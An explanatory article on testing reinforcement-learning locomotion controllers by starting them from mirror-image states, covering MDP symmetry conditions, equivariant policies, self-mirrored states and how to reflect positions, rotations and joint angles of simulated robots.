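# Testing Learned Controllers with Mirrored States

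## Learned controllers and why a high score can mislead

A mirrored-state test checks a learned controller, the function (usually a neural network) that decides from moment to moment how a robot moves its joints. The tester takes a state that the controller handles well in a simulator, replaces it with its mirror image, and lets the same controller continue from there. Many robots have matching left and right halves, and if the task also favours neither side, as in running straight ahead, the mirrored state is exactly as manageable as the original. A fall from the mirrored state is then due to the controller rather than a harder situation. Researchers have published few direct tests of this kind, and much of the evidence comes from related experiments.

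In *Walker2D*, a task from Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated environments, a flat figure with a torso and two jointed legs has to travel to the right. Suppose a controller makes the figure run from start to finish without falling. A tester pauses the simulation in mid-stride, with the right leg swinging forward and the left leg pushing off behind, and swaps the two legs' angles and speeds. The torso keeps its height, lean and speed, so the figure looks the same from the side. The tester then restarts the simulation with the same controller to see whether the figure keeps running.

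In an even gait, the legs exchange places every half stride, so the controller regularly encounters both a pose and its mirror image. But learned gaits can be lopsided, and a controller with a lopsided gait may hardly ever have encountered the mirrored pose. *PhoneBot* (2026), which describes a low-cost humanoid robot built around a smartphone, compares two versions of a walking controller, one of which also trained on mirrored copies of its experience. Without the mirrored copies, the gait's joint angles differed by 0.254 radians (about 15 degrees) from those of its mirror image half a cycle later. With them, the difference was 0.003 radians. *PhoneBot* measured the gait itself and did not restart the robot in a mirrored pose. Similarly, *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain* (2022) reports that a learned controller for a four-legged robot did not perform equally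 well on the two sides of a symmetric body.

As *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) puts it, a character with a symmetric body should respond to a mirrored pose with the mirrored action. Ordinary training does not guarantee this.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe a task like the walker's as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has these parts:

- a set of states *s*, each a full description of the situation at one instant;
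- a set of actions *a* open to the controller;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward r(s, a), a number that scores each step;
- a distribution of starting states;
- a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The test with the exchanged legs relies on this. If the tester sets the full state, including both positions and speeds, the simulator continues as it would if it had reached that state by running.

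The controller receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state. The walker's observation is a list of 17 numbers: the height and lean of the torso, the angles of the six joints (hip, knee and ankle on each leg), and nine velocities, which are the torso's forward and vertical speed, its rate of rotation, and the rates at which the six joints turn. By default, Gymnasium leaves out the distance travelled, since a runner doesn't need it. The action is six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torque at each joint. (Other controllers output target angles instead, and a separate motor loop drives the joints towards them.) A three-dimensional body needs more numbers. Gymnasium's *Humanoid* has 17 joint torques and 348 observed numbers, including four for the torso's orientation and many for masses and forces.

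A controller, or policy, is a function π from observations to actions. If the controller is a neural network, this function is a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights. One run of the controller in the simulator is called a rollout, and the sum of its rewards is called the return.

At each step the walker's reward is

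r = 1 + v − 0.001 ‖a‖²,

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and the last term is a small charge for effort. The 1 is a bonus for staying up. A step lasts 0.008 seconds and a rollout at most 1,000 steps, so a full run takes eight seconds. A walker that merely stood still would collect about 1,000. The walkers that Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained with one standard method averaged 5,717, which works out at something like 4.7 metres a second for the whole eight seconds. Training algorithms commonly maximise a discounted version of the return, the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

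Three training algorithms come up again and again in the experiments:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to predict the discounted return that would follow each available action, and the controller picks the action with the highest prediction.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the controller directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more probable, with a limit on how much credit one update can take for changing those probabilities.
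- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a controller together with a predictor of return, and adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, represent the two main families of methods with DQN, which learns values, and PPO, which optimises the policy itself. Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, instead distinguish PPO, which learns from rollouts of the current controller, from SAC, which also reuses stored experience.

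### How few states the score covers

Most machine learning systems are given their training data, but a controller of this kind generates its own by acting in a simulator and learning from the resulting states. As it improves, it spends more of its time in the states that its improved behaviour leads to. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy example to show how this can let a controller learn the wrong rule. An agent has to reach the centre of a small cross-shaped grid, and each of the task's four versions has its own starting arm and background colour. Once the agent stops exploring and takes the best path every time, each colour goes with exactly one correct move, so a rule that links colour to move earns the same return as one that links position to move. If the agent instead trains on every state it could reach,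 each colour appears with several different correct moves, and the colour rule no longer works.

The usual evaluation does little to expose such a shortcut, because it starts the controller in the same kind of state as training did. Gymnasium's walker starts each rollout upright, with random noise of at most 0.005 on each position and velocity, which for a joint angle is less than a third of a degree. An ordinary score therefore measures performance almost entirely in on-policy states, the states a controller reaches by its own behaviour. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) calls good performance in these states "repetition" and ranks it as the weakest form of generalisation.

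The rules for ending a rollout further narrow the range of states in the training data. By default, the walker's run stops as soon as its torso sinks below a height of 0.8 or leans by more than one radian, so the data contain nothing about getting up again. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) argued that narrow starts and these stopping rules together produce controllers that they called "trajectory centric". Their walker performed very well when it started upright and close to its usual cycle of movement, but small disturbances made it fall. They also found that a controller with no hidden layers, which used one weighted sum of the observations per joint, reached a return of 5,234 on the walker, against 5,594 for a neural network. With 17 observations and six torques, the simpler controller has 108 adjustable numbers,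 excluding those for its exploration noise.

As a rough estimate, dividing the range of each of the 17 observed numbers into ten bands splits the walker's state space into 10¹⁷ boxes. Lan and colleagues trained their SAC controllers for three million steps, so each controller can have entered at most three million boxes. Most of the others hold poses that are impossible or hopeless. Among the unvisited states, a controller's performance matters only in those that a competent runner could handle.

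Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, studied this by widening the range of starting positions. They trained walkers in a different simulator with TD3, an algorithm that, like SAC, reuses old experience, and drew each starting joint angle from a fraction κ of the joint's range. At κ = 0 every run starts from the same joint angles, and at κ = 1 the legs can start in any position the joints permit. They then compared controllers trained from narrow starts with controllers trained at the same κ as the test.

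| κ in the test | Return after training at the same κ | Return after training at κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| 0.7 | 1,256 | 61 |
| 1 | 585 | 10 |

In the row for 0.3, a controller that had practised on those starts lost almost nothing, so the starts were mostly manageable, but the narrowly trained controller lost about three quarters of its return. The effect varies with the body. On a simulated two-legged cheetah, the narrowly trained controller did slightly better than the broadly trained one at full width (2,118 against 2,002). Reda and colleagues think this is because such a body is stable once it has come to rest on the ground, so many different starts soon lead to similar states.

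Lan and colleagues tested controllers from states that other controllers had reached in successful runs, so their test avoids the objection that random joint angles are an odd thing to ask of a runner. They trained ten controllers per algorithm, kept each one's best 100 rollouts out of 200, and sampled five states from each of those. A different controller then took over from each state. Humanoids trained with PPO fell in 3.9 per cent of ordinary tests and in 81.6 per cent of takeovers from other PPO controllers, which differed only in the random numbers used in training. PPO walkers never failed from states in their own best runs but failed from 70.1 per cent of those in one another's. SAC did better, though its humanoids' failure rate still rose from 0.92 to 38 per cent. The four-legged ant was again the easy case, with PPO failing in about 3.5 per cent of takeovers. Lan and colleagues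 observed that each SAC humanoid ran with its upper body fixed in a different posture. A controller that took over had to move the body into its own posture without losing balance, and often it couldn't.

Neither experiment used mirrored states, but together they suggest that a high return is weak evidence of how a controller behaves outside the states it usually visits.

### What a tester needs

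Testing a controller off that path requires states that are new to it and still fair. New states are easy to find, but many are useless, such as one where a robot is already toppling and will fall whatever the controller does. Lan and colleagues therefore restrict their test to controllable states, those from which at least one controller can still do well. They remark that such states are difficult to find, and their own method required a population of other trained controllers. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) also note in *Gimitest*, a paper on a testing tool of that name, that most simulated environments offer no ready way for a tester to choose the starting conditions.

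The tester also has to know what good behaviour in the new state would look like. The return of 585 in the bottom row of Reda's table is harder to judge than a fall, because it might reflect a poor controller or a set of starts from which no controller could run far. Witty and colleagues met the same difficulty in a video game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid. They started a trained DQN agent with one line already filled in, and it collected roughly a tenth of its usual reward even though it had slightly less to do. To tell whether the agent was weak or the situation was hard, they trained new agents on each altered version of the game for comparison. This works but takes a lot of extra training. Software testers call a procedure that decides whether an outcome is correct a test oracle, and none is readily available for most unfamiliar states of a robot.

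A mirrored state is a fair test because it reflects a state from the controller's own successful run, and Zhen and colleagues prove that in a symmetric environment the best achievable return is the same from both states. The mirrored state is also often new to a lopsided controller. The original run provides the standard for comparison, since the actions that worked in the original state will, once reflected, work in the mirrored one.

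## What it means for an environment to be symmetric

Halvagal and colleagues use a grid of four cells to introduce the kind of symmetry that a mirrored-state test relies on. An agent in the grid can move up, down, left or right, and it earns a reward only when it reaches the top-right cell. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from the bottom-left cell to the top-right one swaps the other two cells and leaves the two on the diagonal in place. The reflection also swaps up with right and down with left.

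Moving up from the bottom-right cell reaches the goal, and so does moving right from the top-left cell. The other moves from these two cells also match, so once we know the value of each move in the bottom-right cell, we know the values for the top-left cell too. A table for this grid has 16 entries, one for each cell and move, and the fold matches them up in eight pairs.

### The conditions

In general, let M be the reflection map, the rule that turns a state s into its mirror image M(s) and an action a into its mirror image M(a). Applying M twice gives back the original. An environment is symmetric under M if, for every s, a and s′,

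P(M(s′) | M(s), M(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

and

r(M(s), M(a)) = r(s, a).

Under the first condition, reflecting both the situation and the action reflects whatever happens next, with the same probabilities. In a simulator without randomness, where the next state is some function f(s, a), it becomes f(M(s), M(a)) = M(f(s, a)). Reflecting and then advancing the simulation by a step gives the same state as advancing it and then reflecting. (If states vary continuously, P is a probability density. The equation stays the same, because a map that only swaps numbers and flips their signs doesn't stretch the space.)

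The rules for ending a rollout have to be symmetric as well. In a textbook MDP, a rollout ends in a state that yields no further reward, so the two equations already cover this case. Simulators usually check for the end separately, so a tester has to confirm that s ends a rollout exactly when M(s) does. The planar walker passes because its rule depends on the height and lean of the torso, and exchanging the legs changes neither. A rule that ended the rollout when the left knee touched the ground would fail. If there is a step limit, a rollout from M(s) can match one from s only if both have the same number of steps left.

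The walker's reward also meets its symmetry condition. Swapping the legs doesn't change the forward speed, and the effort penalty adds up the squares of the six torques, so their order doesn't matter.

If the robot has a goal, the reflection has to include it. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (Mittal, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) counts the goal as part of the state, so reflecting the state reflects the goal too. For example, a target on the robot's left moves to its right. Reflecting the body but not the target would produce a different task, possibly a harder one.

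Neither equation includes the distribution of starting states, so an environment can be symmetric even if every run begins with the left foot forward. A controller trained there would get more practice on one side, but the mirrored states would be just as easy to control as the originals.

Two works from 2001 introduced the idea to reinforcement learning. Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, defined symmetries of MDPs and derived algorithms that exploit them. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, placed these symmetries in a more general theory, using homomorphisms, a concept borrowed from the study of finite automata. An MDP homomorphism maps the states and actions of one MDP onto those of another, often smaller one, and the map for actions may differ from state to state. It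 must preserve every reward and the probability of moving into each group of states that map to the same state.

Merging every state with its mirror image gives a map of this kind. The four-cell grid shrinks to three states: the start, the goal, and "one step from the goal". Ravindran and Barto mainly wanted to solve the smaller problem and carry the solution back to the larger one. For a tester, the useful part of their theory is a theorem about values.

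### Why a state and its mirror image are worth the same

Let V*(s) be the highest expected discounted return that any controller can achieve from s, and let Q*(s, a) be the highest it can achieve after first taking action a. Value iteration, a standard way to compute them, starts with V₀(s) = 0 for every state and then repeats two steps:

Qₙ₊₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′)

Vₙ₊₁(s) = the largest Qₙ₊₁(s, a) over all actions a

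The sum runs over all next states s′, and Vₙ(s) is the best discounted return achievable in n steps.

Suppose that Vₙ(M(s)) = Vₙ(s) for every state, which is certainly true for n = 0, where all values are zero. For the mirrored state and action, the first step gives

Qₙ₊₁(M(s), M(a)) = r(M(s), M(a)) + γ Σ P(M(s′) | M(s), M(a)) Vₙ(M(s′)).

The sum now runs over M(s′) instead of s′, which makes no difference, because M only puts the states in another order. The symmetry conditions let us remove M from the reward and from the probabilities, and the assumption about Vₙ lets us remove it from the last factor. What remains is Qₙ₊₁(s, a). M also only reorders the actions, so the largest value over all actions is the same in both states, and Vₙ₊₁(M(s)) = Vₙ₊₁(s). The equality therefore holds for every n. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, Vₙ and Qₙ converge to V* and Q*, which gives

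V*(M(s)) = V*(s) and Q*(M(s), M(a)) = Q*(s, a).

In the grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the first round gives both cells next to the goal a value of 1. The second round gives the start 0.9, and the values don't change after that.

Ravindran and Barto prove the same result for all homomorphisms between finite MDPs, also by induction. Zhen and colleagues give a shorter proof for reflections. V* is the only solution of the Bellman optimality equation, and the reflected function V*(M(s)) also solves it, so the two are equal. Unlike this argument, the induction also covers runs of a fixed length without discounting. Over the walker's 1,000 steps, V₁₀₀₀ is equal in s and M(s) even with γ = 1.

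The best possible return is rarely known for a robot, however, and the controller under test is rarely the best possible. A second result avoids both problems. For any controller π, define the mirrored controller

πᴹ(s) = M(π(M(s))).

It reflects the state, feeds the result to π, and reflects π's answer back. Now start π in s and πᴹ in M(s). The mirrored controller turns M(s) back into s, obtains the action a that π takes there, and outputs M(a). By the symmetry conditions it earns the same reward as π, and it moves to M(s′) with exactly the probability that π moves to s′. The same holds at the next step and at every later one. If V(s; π) stands for the expected return of π from s, then

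V(M(s); πᴹ) = V(s; π).

Mittal and colleagues use a closely related identity for an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turns out than the controller's average from the same state. They also point out that the identity generally fails if the original controller acts in both states.

This argument holds for any controller π, good or bad. If a mediocre controller keeps the walker up for eight seconds from s, its mirrored version keeps it up for eight seconds from M(s), so at least one controller can handle the mirrored state. If π earns less from M(s) than from s, the shortfall is due to the controller rather than the state. Because V(s; π) equals V(M(s); πᴹ), the shortfall is the difference between what πᴹ and π earn from M(s).

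### Mirrored actions, not identical ones

"Treating mirrored states alike" could mean two things. An invariant controller gives the same action in both states, so that π(M(s)) = π(s). An equivariant controller gives the mirrored action:

π(M(s)) = M(π(s)).

Values are invariant under reflection, meaning that a state and its mirror image have the same value. Good behaviour is usually equivariant, meaning that the action is mirrored along with the state. In the grid, an agent that moved up from both cells would reach the goal from the bottom-right cell but hit the wall from the top-left one. A controller that chooses at random is equivariant if it picks M(a) in M(s) with the same probability as it picks a in s. An equivariant controller is identical to its mirrored version, so it earns the same expected return from s and from M(s).

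Older work on simplifying MDPs grouped states by what the same action does in each. Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) puts two states in one block if, for each action, both have the same probability of moving to each block. When the rewards match too, researchers call such states bisimilar. Ravindran and Barto illustrate this with a grid in which every cell of the top row is a goal. All cells in a row are bisimilar, because moving north brings each one step closer to a goal, and an invariant controller is enough. But the method can't simplify a grid with its goal in one corner, because the equivalent moves from two mirrored cells point in different directions.

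Two states can also share a best action without being otherwise equivalent. In the four-cell grid, moving up is a best action both at the start and in the bottom-right cell, but the start is two steps from the goal and the bottom-right cell is only one. The table shows how all three relations apply to the grid.

| Relation | What has to match | Bottom-right and top-left cells | Start and bottom-right cell |
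|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | What *a* does in one and M(*a*) does in the other | Yes | No |
| Bisimilar | What the same action does in both | No | No |
| Shared best action | One best action | No | Yes |

Halvagal and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of all pairs of states in a larger maze shared a best action, but only 2.4 per cent were equivalent under the maze's symmetries. Of the equivalent pairs, 38 per cent had different best actions. A tester who expected the same action in equivalent states would have wrongly penalised a perfect controller on those pairs.

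### Must the best controller be equivariant?

Since Q*(M(s), M(a)) = Q*(s, a), an action is optimal in s exactly when its mirror image is optimal in M(s). Zhen and colleagues use this to build an optimal controller that is also equivariant. In each state, it chooses uniformly at random among all the optimal actions. Ravindran and Barto similarly assign equal probability to actions that correspond to the same action in the smaller problem. A variant that doesn't require listing the optimal actions starts with any optimal controller π and tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether π or πᴹ acts. Both always choose an optimal action, so the mixture is optimal. It is also equivariant, because reflecting it swaps π and πᴹ, which are equally likely to act.

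Other optimal controllers need not be equivariant. On an open three-by-three grid with the goal in the top-right corner, going right as far as possible and then up is a shortest route from every cell. A controller that follows this rule moves right from the middle of the bottom row and also from the middle of the left column, where the mirrored action would be up. Both moves are equally good there, so the controller loses nothing by departing from the mirrored action. But an optimal controller can't earn less from M(s) than from s.

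Without randomness, an equivariant controller is easy to construct for most states. It takes a best action in one state of each mirrored pair and the mirror image of that action in the other. This method doesn't work where a state is its own mirror image. Zhen and colleagues include a version of their theorem for deterministic controllers, but their proof doesn't cover this case. They put all actions in a fixed order, pick the first of the best ones, and assume that reflection preserves the order. A reflection that changes any action can't preserve the order, because if a came before M(a), reflecting both would put M(a) before a.

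### States that are their own mirror image

Suppose that M(s) = s. A deterministic equivariant controller then has to satisfy

π(s) = π(M(s)) = M(π(s)),

so the action it chooses must be its own mirror image too. Consider a vehicle heading straight for a post. It steers with a number between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right), and reflection changes the sign. The only self-mirrored action is 0, which means driving into the post. If passing on either side earns 1 and a collision earns 0, a controller that always swerves left earns 1. So does one that tosses a coin, which is equivariant as well, because it swerves left and right equally often. Once the vehicle has begun to turn, its state is no longer self-mirrored, and the controller can continue on the side it has chosen. The deterministic equivariant controller earns 0.

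The problem is worse in the four-cell grid. The start lies on the fold, and none of the four moves is its own mirror image, so a deterministic equivariant controller has no permissible first move.

Random choice doesn't always solve the problem in practice. As Zhen and colleagues note, controllers for continuous actions typically choose actions by sampling from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread depend on the state. If such a controller is equivariant, its mean in a self-mirrored state must also be self-mirrored. For the vehicle, that mean is straight ahead, and because a bell curve peaks at its mean, straight ahead would be the most likely steering command. The controller couldn't favor both left and right while avoiding the middle.

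Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* that a symmetric action in a symmetric state necessarily produces another symmetric state. In the notation above, and without randomness, M(f(s, a)) = f(M(s), M(a)) = f(s, a). If a character starts upright with its arms stretched out to the sides, they expect it to end up hopping, because few ways of moving forward keep both halves of the body in the same position throughout. Mittal and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot taking its first step from a square stance. A perfectly symmetric controller can't lift the right front foot first, because it would have to lift the matching feet as well.

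Abdolhosseini and colleagues add that states close to a self-mirrored one can cause problems too. A network's output normally changes gradually with its input, so a vehicle very slightly off centre would still steer only weakly.

Their simple remedy is to add random noise to each joint at the start, as Gymnasium does for its walker. This worked in most of their experiments, but the character still occasionally settled into a hop. Another remedy gives the controller a clock that marks its position in the gait cycle. The learned controller acts directly during the first half of each cycle, and its mirrored version takes over during the second half. The clock determines which foot goes first, so the controller can step off from a perfectly even stance.

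A mirrored-state test is uninformative in a self-mirrored state, because the state and its mirror image are the same. A preference for one side there isn't a fault either. The walker seldom reaches such a state while running, since its two legs would have to match in three joint angles and three joint speeds, leaving only 11 of the 17 observed numbers free to vary. When the legs pass each other in mid-stride, their hip angles match for an instant, but one leg is swinging forward and the other back. A standing start is much closer to being self-mirrored.

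### An even gait and a symmetric controller

Mittal and colleagues distinguish between motion symmetry and task symmetry in a robot's behaviour. A motion is symmetric if the left and right legs make the same movements, usually half a cycle apart. Task symmetry means that the robot meets mirrored goals with mirrored behaviour. Their example is a four-legged robot that has to climb a tall box. It may need to put one leg up before the others, which makes its motion asymmetric. But the robot's front and back halves also match, so a box behind it poses the same problem as a box in front. If its controller has task symmetry, the robot climbs backwards in the same way it climbs forwards, using its hind legs as it would its front legs. It could also turn round first, but that would take extra time and energy.

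Equivariance is a form of task symmetry, and it doesn't guarantee an even gait. Abdolhosseini and colleagues mention the gallop of a four-legged animal, in which one foot leads in every cycle. A fully symmetric controller can produce such a gait. They also describe a two-legged character that always keeps the same foot in front, perhaps because this helps its balance. Once it starts in that pose, it can continue that way indefinitely.

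An equivariant controller can still have a lopsided gait, such as a gallop or a limp. Suppose it gallops from s with the left foot leading. If it starts in M(s) instead, every action and every later state is the mirror image of the original, so it gallops just as fast with the right foot leading. The starting state determines which of the two gaits appears.

An even gait requires something more. If a cycle lasts T steps, the state has to turn into its own mirror image every half cycle:

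s(t + T/2) = M(s(t)).

Gait symmetry is a property of a single rollout, whereas equivariance compares what the controller does in two different states. Mittal and colleagues therefore reject gait measures for judging whether a controller treats equivalent goals alike. They instead measure its return and how far its actions in mirrored states are from being mirror images of each other. For the same reason, the lopsided gait that *PhoneBot* measured in a controller trained without mirrored data doesn't by itself show that the controller would fail from a mirrored pose.

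An even gait does not guarantee an equivariant controller either. A robot with a perfectly even gait visits the mirror image of every state in its cycle, and in those states the controller must at least produce the mirrored movement. The gait does not require this in states outside the cycle, so the robot might recover when its left foot catches on something but fall when its right foot does.

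## How to build the mirrored state of a simulated robot

In code, the reflection map M is mostly a list of swaps and sign changes. Each number in the mirrored state is one of the numbers in the original state, sometimes with the opposite sign. *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* (Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) mirrors the observations and actions of a simulated four-legged robot and describes the operation as essentially a matrix multiplication, which takes very little computation. The matrix for a map made of swaps and sign changes has a single 1 or −1 in each row and zeros everywhere else.

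Most of the work is getting every sign right. A single wrong sign produces a different state, perhaps one that no controller could handle, and we could learn nothing about the controller from a fall that starts there.

The mirror is the vertical plane y = 0, where x points forward, y left and z up. This plane has to suit the task as well as the robot's body. If the robot runs along a straight track, the plane should follow the track's centre line, so that a robot ten centimetres to the left of the line has a mirrored state ten centimetres to the right. On open, flat ground where sideways position doesn't matter, the tester can leave y unchanged, but the heading must still change sign if the task rewards travel along x.

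### Positions, velocities and rotations

Positions, velocities and forces behave like arrows. The mirror reverses the part of an arrow that points straight at it and leaves the rest:

(x, y, z) becomes (x, −y, z)

(vx, vy, vz) becomes (vx, −vy, vz)

Zhen and colleagues give a formula for reflection in a mirror facing any direction. If u is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror, reflection multiplies every vector by R = I − 2uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Here u is (0, 1, 0), so R is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, −1 and 1.

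Angular velocity also consists of three numbers, the rates of turning about the three axes, but its signs change the other way round:

(ωx, ωy, ωz) becomes (−ωx, ωy, −ωz)

When a robot turns left on the spot beside a mirror, its reflection turns right, so ωz changes sign even though the z axis is parallel to the mirror. When the robot pitches forwards, its reflection also pitches forwards, so ωy stays the same even though the y axis is perpendicular to the mirror.

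Numbers give the same result. A robot that turns left at one radian per second has ω = (0, 0, 1), and a point one metre ahead of its centre moves left with velocity (0, 1, 0). In the mirror, this point is still one metre ahead but moves right, with velocity (0, −1, 0). Only ω = (0, 0, −1) produces that motion. In general, turning gives a point at position p the velocity ω × p, a cross product, and reflecting both factors of a cross product adds a minus sign:

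(Ra) × (Rb) = −R(a × b)

The mirrored angular velocity must therefore be −Rω for every point of the mirrored body to move as the reflection of the original point. Physicists call quantities that transform this way, such as angular velocity and torque, pseudovectors.

The rule for orientation follows. A rotation through an angle α about a unit axis n has the quaternion

(w, x, y, z) = (cos α/2, nx sin α/2, ny sin α/2, nz sin α/2).

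The mirror image of a rotation about the axis (nx, ny, nz) is a rotation through the same angle about the axis (−nx, ny, −nz), so the quaternion (w, x, y, z) becomes (w, −x, y, −z). Zhen and colleagues work with rotation matrices instead and show that an orientation O becomes ROR, where R is the reflection matrix. We can use this to find the mirrored roll, pitch and yaw, the angles for leaning sideways, leaning forwards and turning. O is a product of three rotations, one about each axis. Since RR = I, we can insert RR between the factors and reflect each rotation separately. This reverses the rotations about x and z but not the one about y, so roll and yaw change sign and pitch stays the same.

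These rules hold for velocities along the world's axes and for velocities along the robot's own axes.

### Joints and motors

A mirror turns a robot's left leg into a right leg, and no simulator can do that to a rigid robot. However, *Morphological symmetries in robot learning*, by Ordonez-Apraez, Martin and colleagues, explains that a robot whose two halves match can imitate its reflection by turning its body and changing the pose of its limbs. The paper's illustration shows the humanoid robot Atlas beside its mirrored pose, and the lettering on its chest reads normally in both because the robot itself has not been reflected. To build the mirrored state, the tester therefore gives each leg the mirror image of the other leg's pose.

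The sign of each joint angle depends on the model file, which lists an axis for every hinge. Suppose the left joint turns about the unit axis a and its partner on the right about the unit axis b. By the rule for rotations, the mirror image of a turn through q about a is a turn through q about −Ra. If b points the same way as −Ra, the angle moves across unchanged. If b points the opposite way, the angle changes sign. As a formula,

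sign = b · (−Ra) = −ax bx + ay by − az bz.

Both axes have to be in the same coordinates, such as the torso's with every joint at zero, because some model files give each axis in the frame of its own limb. If the formula gives neither 1 nor −1, the tester has paired the wrong joints or the two sides of the model differ. A sign alone is enough only if the robot's pose is symmetric when every joint is at zero. Otherwise, the map also needs an added constant.

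Knees and forward-swinging hips usually turn about y on both sides, so their sign is +1 and the left and right values are simply swapped. Mistakes are easy to make with the hip joint that moves a leg sideways. It turns about x, and a positive turn about x moves a hanging foot to the left, which is outwards for the left leg. If the model uses the axis (1, 0, 0) for both hips, a positive angle also moves the right foot to the left, which is inwards. A left leg that is 0.2 radians out to the side then has the angle 0.2, and a right leg in the mirrored pose has −0.2, so the sign is −1, as the formula gives. If the model uses (−1, 0, 0) for the right hip, a positive angle moves either leg outwards and the sign is +1. Abdolhosseini and colleagues recommend flipping all the axes on one side except those along y, because this avoids the extra sign changes.

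A joint on the midline has no partner, so it keeps its place, and the formula applies with b = a. Its angle stays the same if its axis is along y and changes sign if its axis is along x or z. The Booster T1, the humanoid trained to play football in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), has two such joints in its neck. The angle that turns the head changes sign, while the angle that nods it stays the same.

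The three-dimensional character that Abdolhosseini and colleagues used has 21 joints. Eighteen are in the limbs and form nine left-right pairs. The other three are in the abdomen, and mirroring keeps the sign of the angle about y but reverses the signs of the angles about x and z. Mirroring Gymnasium's planar walker only requires swapping the values for its two legs, because all its joints turn about y and its torso stays in the plane.

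Joint speeds follow the same swaps and sign changes as joint angles. So do actions, whether torques or target angles, if each motor drives its joint in the direction of the joint's axis. If the model reverses a motor with a negative gear ratio, the tester has to work out the action's sign from the motor's direction. If the simulator scales actions so that −1 and 1 correspond to the joint's limits, the limits on the robot's two sides must also be mirror images.

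### A small biped before and after

One example is a biped with seven joints: a waist that turns about z and, on each leg, a sideways hip about x, a forward hip about y and a knee about y. Both sideways hips use the axis (1, 0, 0). The biped's state has 27 numbers, and 13 of them describe the pelvis.

| Pelvis | Original | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | (2.00, 0.10, 0.85) | (2.00, −0.10, 0.85) |
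| Orientation (w, x, y, z) | (0.983, 0.034, 0.106, 0.144) | (0.983, −0.034, 0.106, −0.144) |
| Velocity (m/s) | (1.20, 0.15, −0.05) | (1.20, −0.15, −0.05) |
| Angular velocity (rad/s) | (0.30, −0.20, 0.50) | (−0.30, −0.20, −0.50) |

The original orientation is a roll of 0.1 radians, a pitch of 0.2 and a yaw of 0.3. In the mirrored state these are −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The remaining 14 numbers are the joint angles and speeds, and the action is seven torques. Each cell below shows the original value before the arrow and the mirrored value after it.

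| Joint | Angle (rad) | Speed (rad/s) | Torque (N m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waist | 0.12 → −0.12 | 0.4 → −0.4 | 2 → −2 |
| Left sideways hip | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.5 → −0.1 | 5 → 12 |
| Right sideways hip | −0.03 → −0.08 | 0.1 → −0.5 | −12 → −5 |
| Left forward hip | −0.40 → 0.25 | −3.0 → 2.0 | −20 → 30 |
| Right forward hip | 0.25 → −0.40 | 2.0 → −3.0 | 30 → −20 |
| Left knee | 0.60 → 0.10 | −1.5 → 0.5 | 8 → 15 |
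| Right knee | 0.10 → 0.60 | 0.5 → −1.5 | 15 → 8 |

A negative angle at the forward hip means the leg is in front of the body, so the robot starts with its left leg forward and bent and its right leg stretched out behind. In the mirrored state, the right leg is forward and bent.

In the original state, the left leg points outwards by 0.08 radians and the right leg by 0.03. In the mirrored state, the left leg must point outwards by 0.03 and the right leg by 0.08. If both hips use the same axis, the original hip angles are 0.08 and −0.03, and the mirrored angles are 0.03 and −0.08. A tester who swapped the angles but forgot to flip their signs would set them to −0.03 and 0.08, and both legs would point inwards. If the model used the axis (−1, 0, 0) for the right hip instead, the original angles would be 0.08 and 0.03, and a plain swap would be correct.

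### The rest of the state

If the tester sets the mirrored positions and velocities in the simulator, it computes the matching contact forces and camera images. A tester who only wants to see which action the controller takes can skip the simulator and give the network a reflected observation, but must then transform each entry of the observation correctly.

| Entry | Treatment in a left-right reflection |
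|---|---|
| Velocity command (forwards, sideways, turning) | Change the sign of the sideways and turning parts |
| Position of a target, ball or foothold | Change the sign of y |
| Direction of gravity along the robot's axes | Change the sign of y |
| Contact force on each foot | Swap the feet, then change the sign of y |
| Grid of terrain heights | Reverse the grid from left to right and keep the heights |
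| Camera image | Flip it, and exchange the left and right cameras |
| Previous action | Reflect it as an action |
| Gait clock | Shift it by half a cycle |
| Time remaining | Leave it alone |

A single controller can need much of this list. *ANYmal Parkour* (Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) trained a four-legged robot to climb and jump. The robot's locomotion controllers receive its joint angles and speeds, the velocity and angular velocity of its body, the direction of gravity, a target position and heading, the time left to reach the target, and a grid of heights covering a two-by-one-metre area around the robot.

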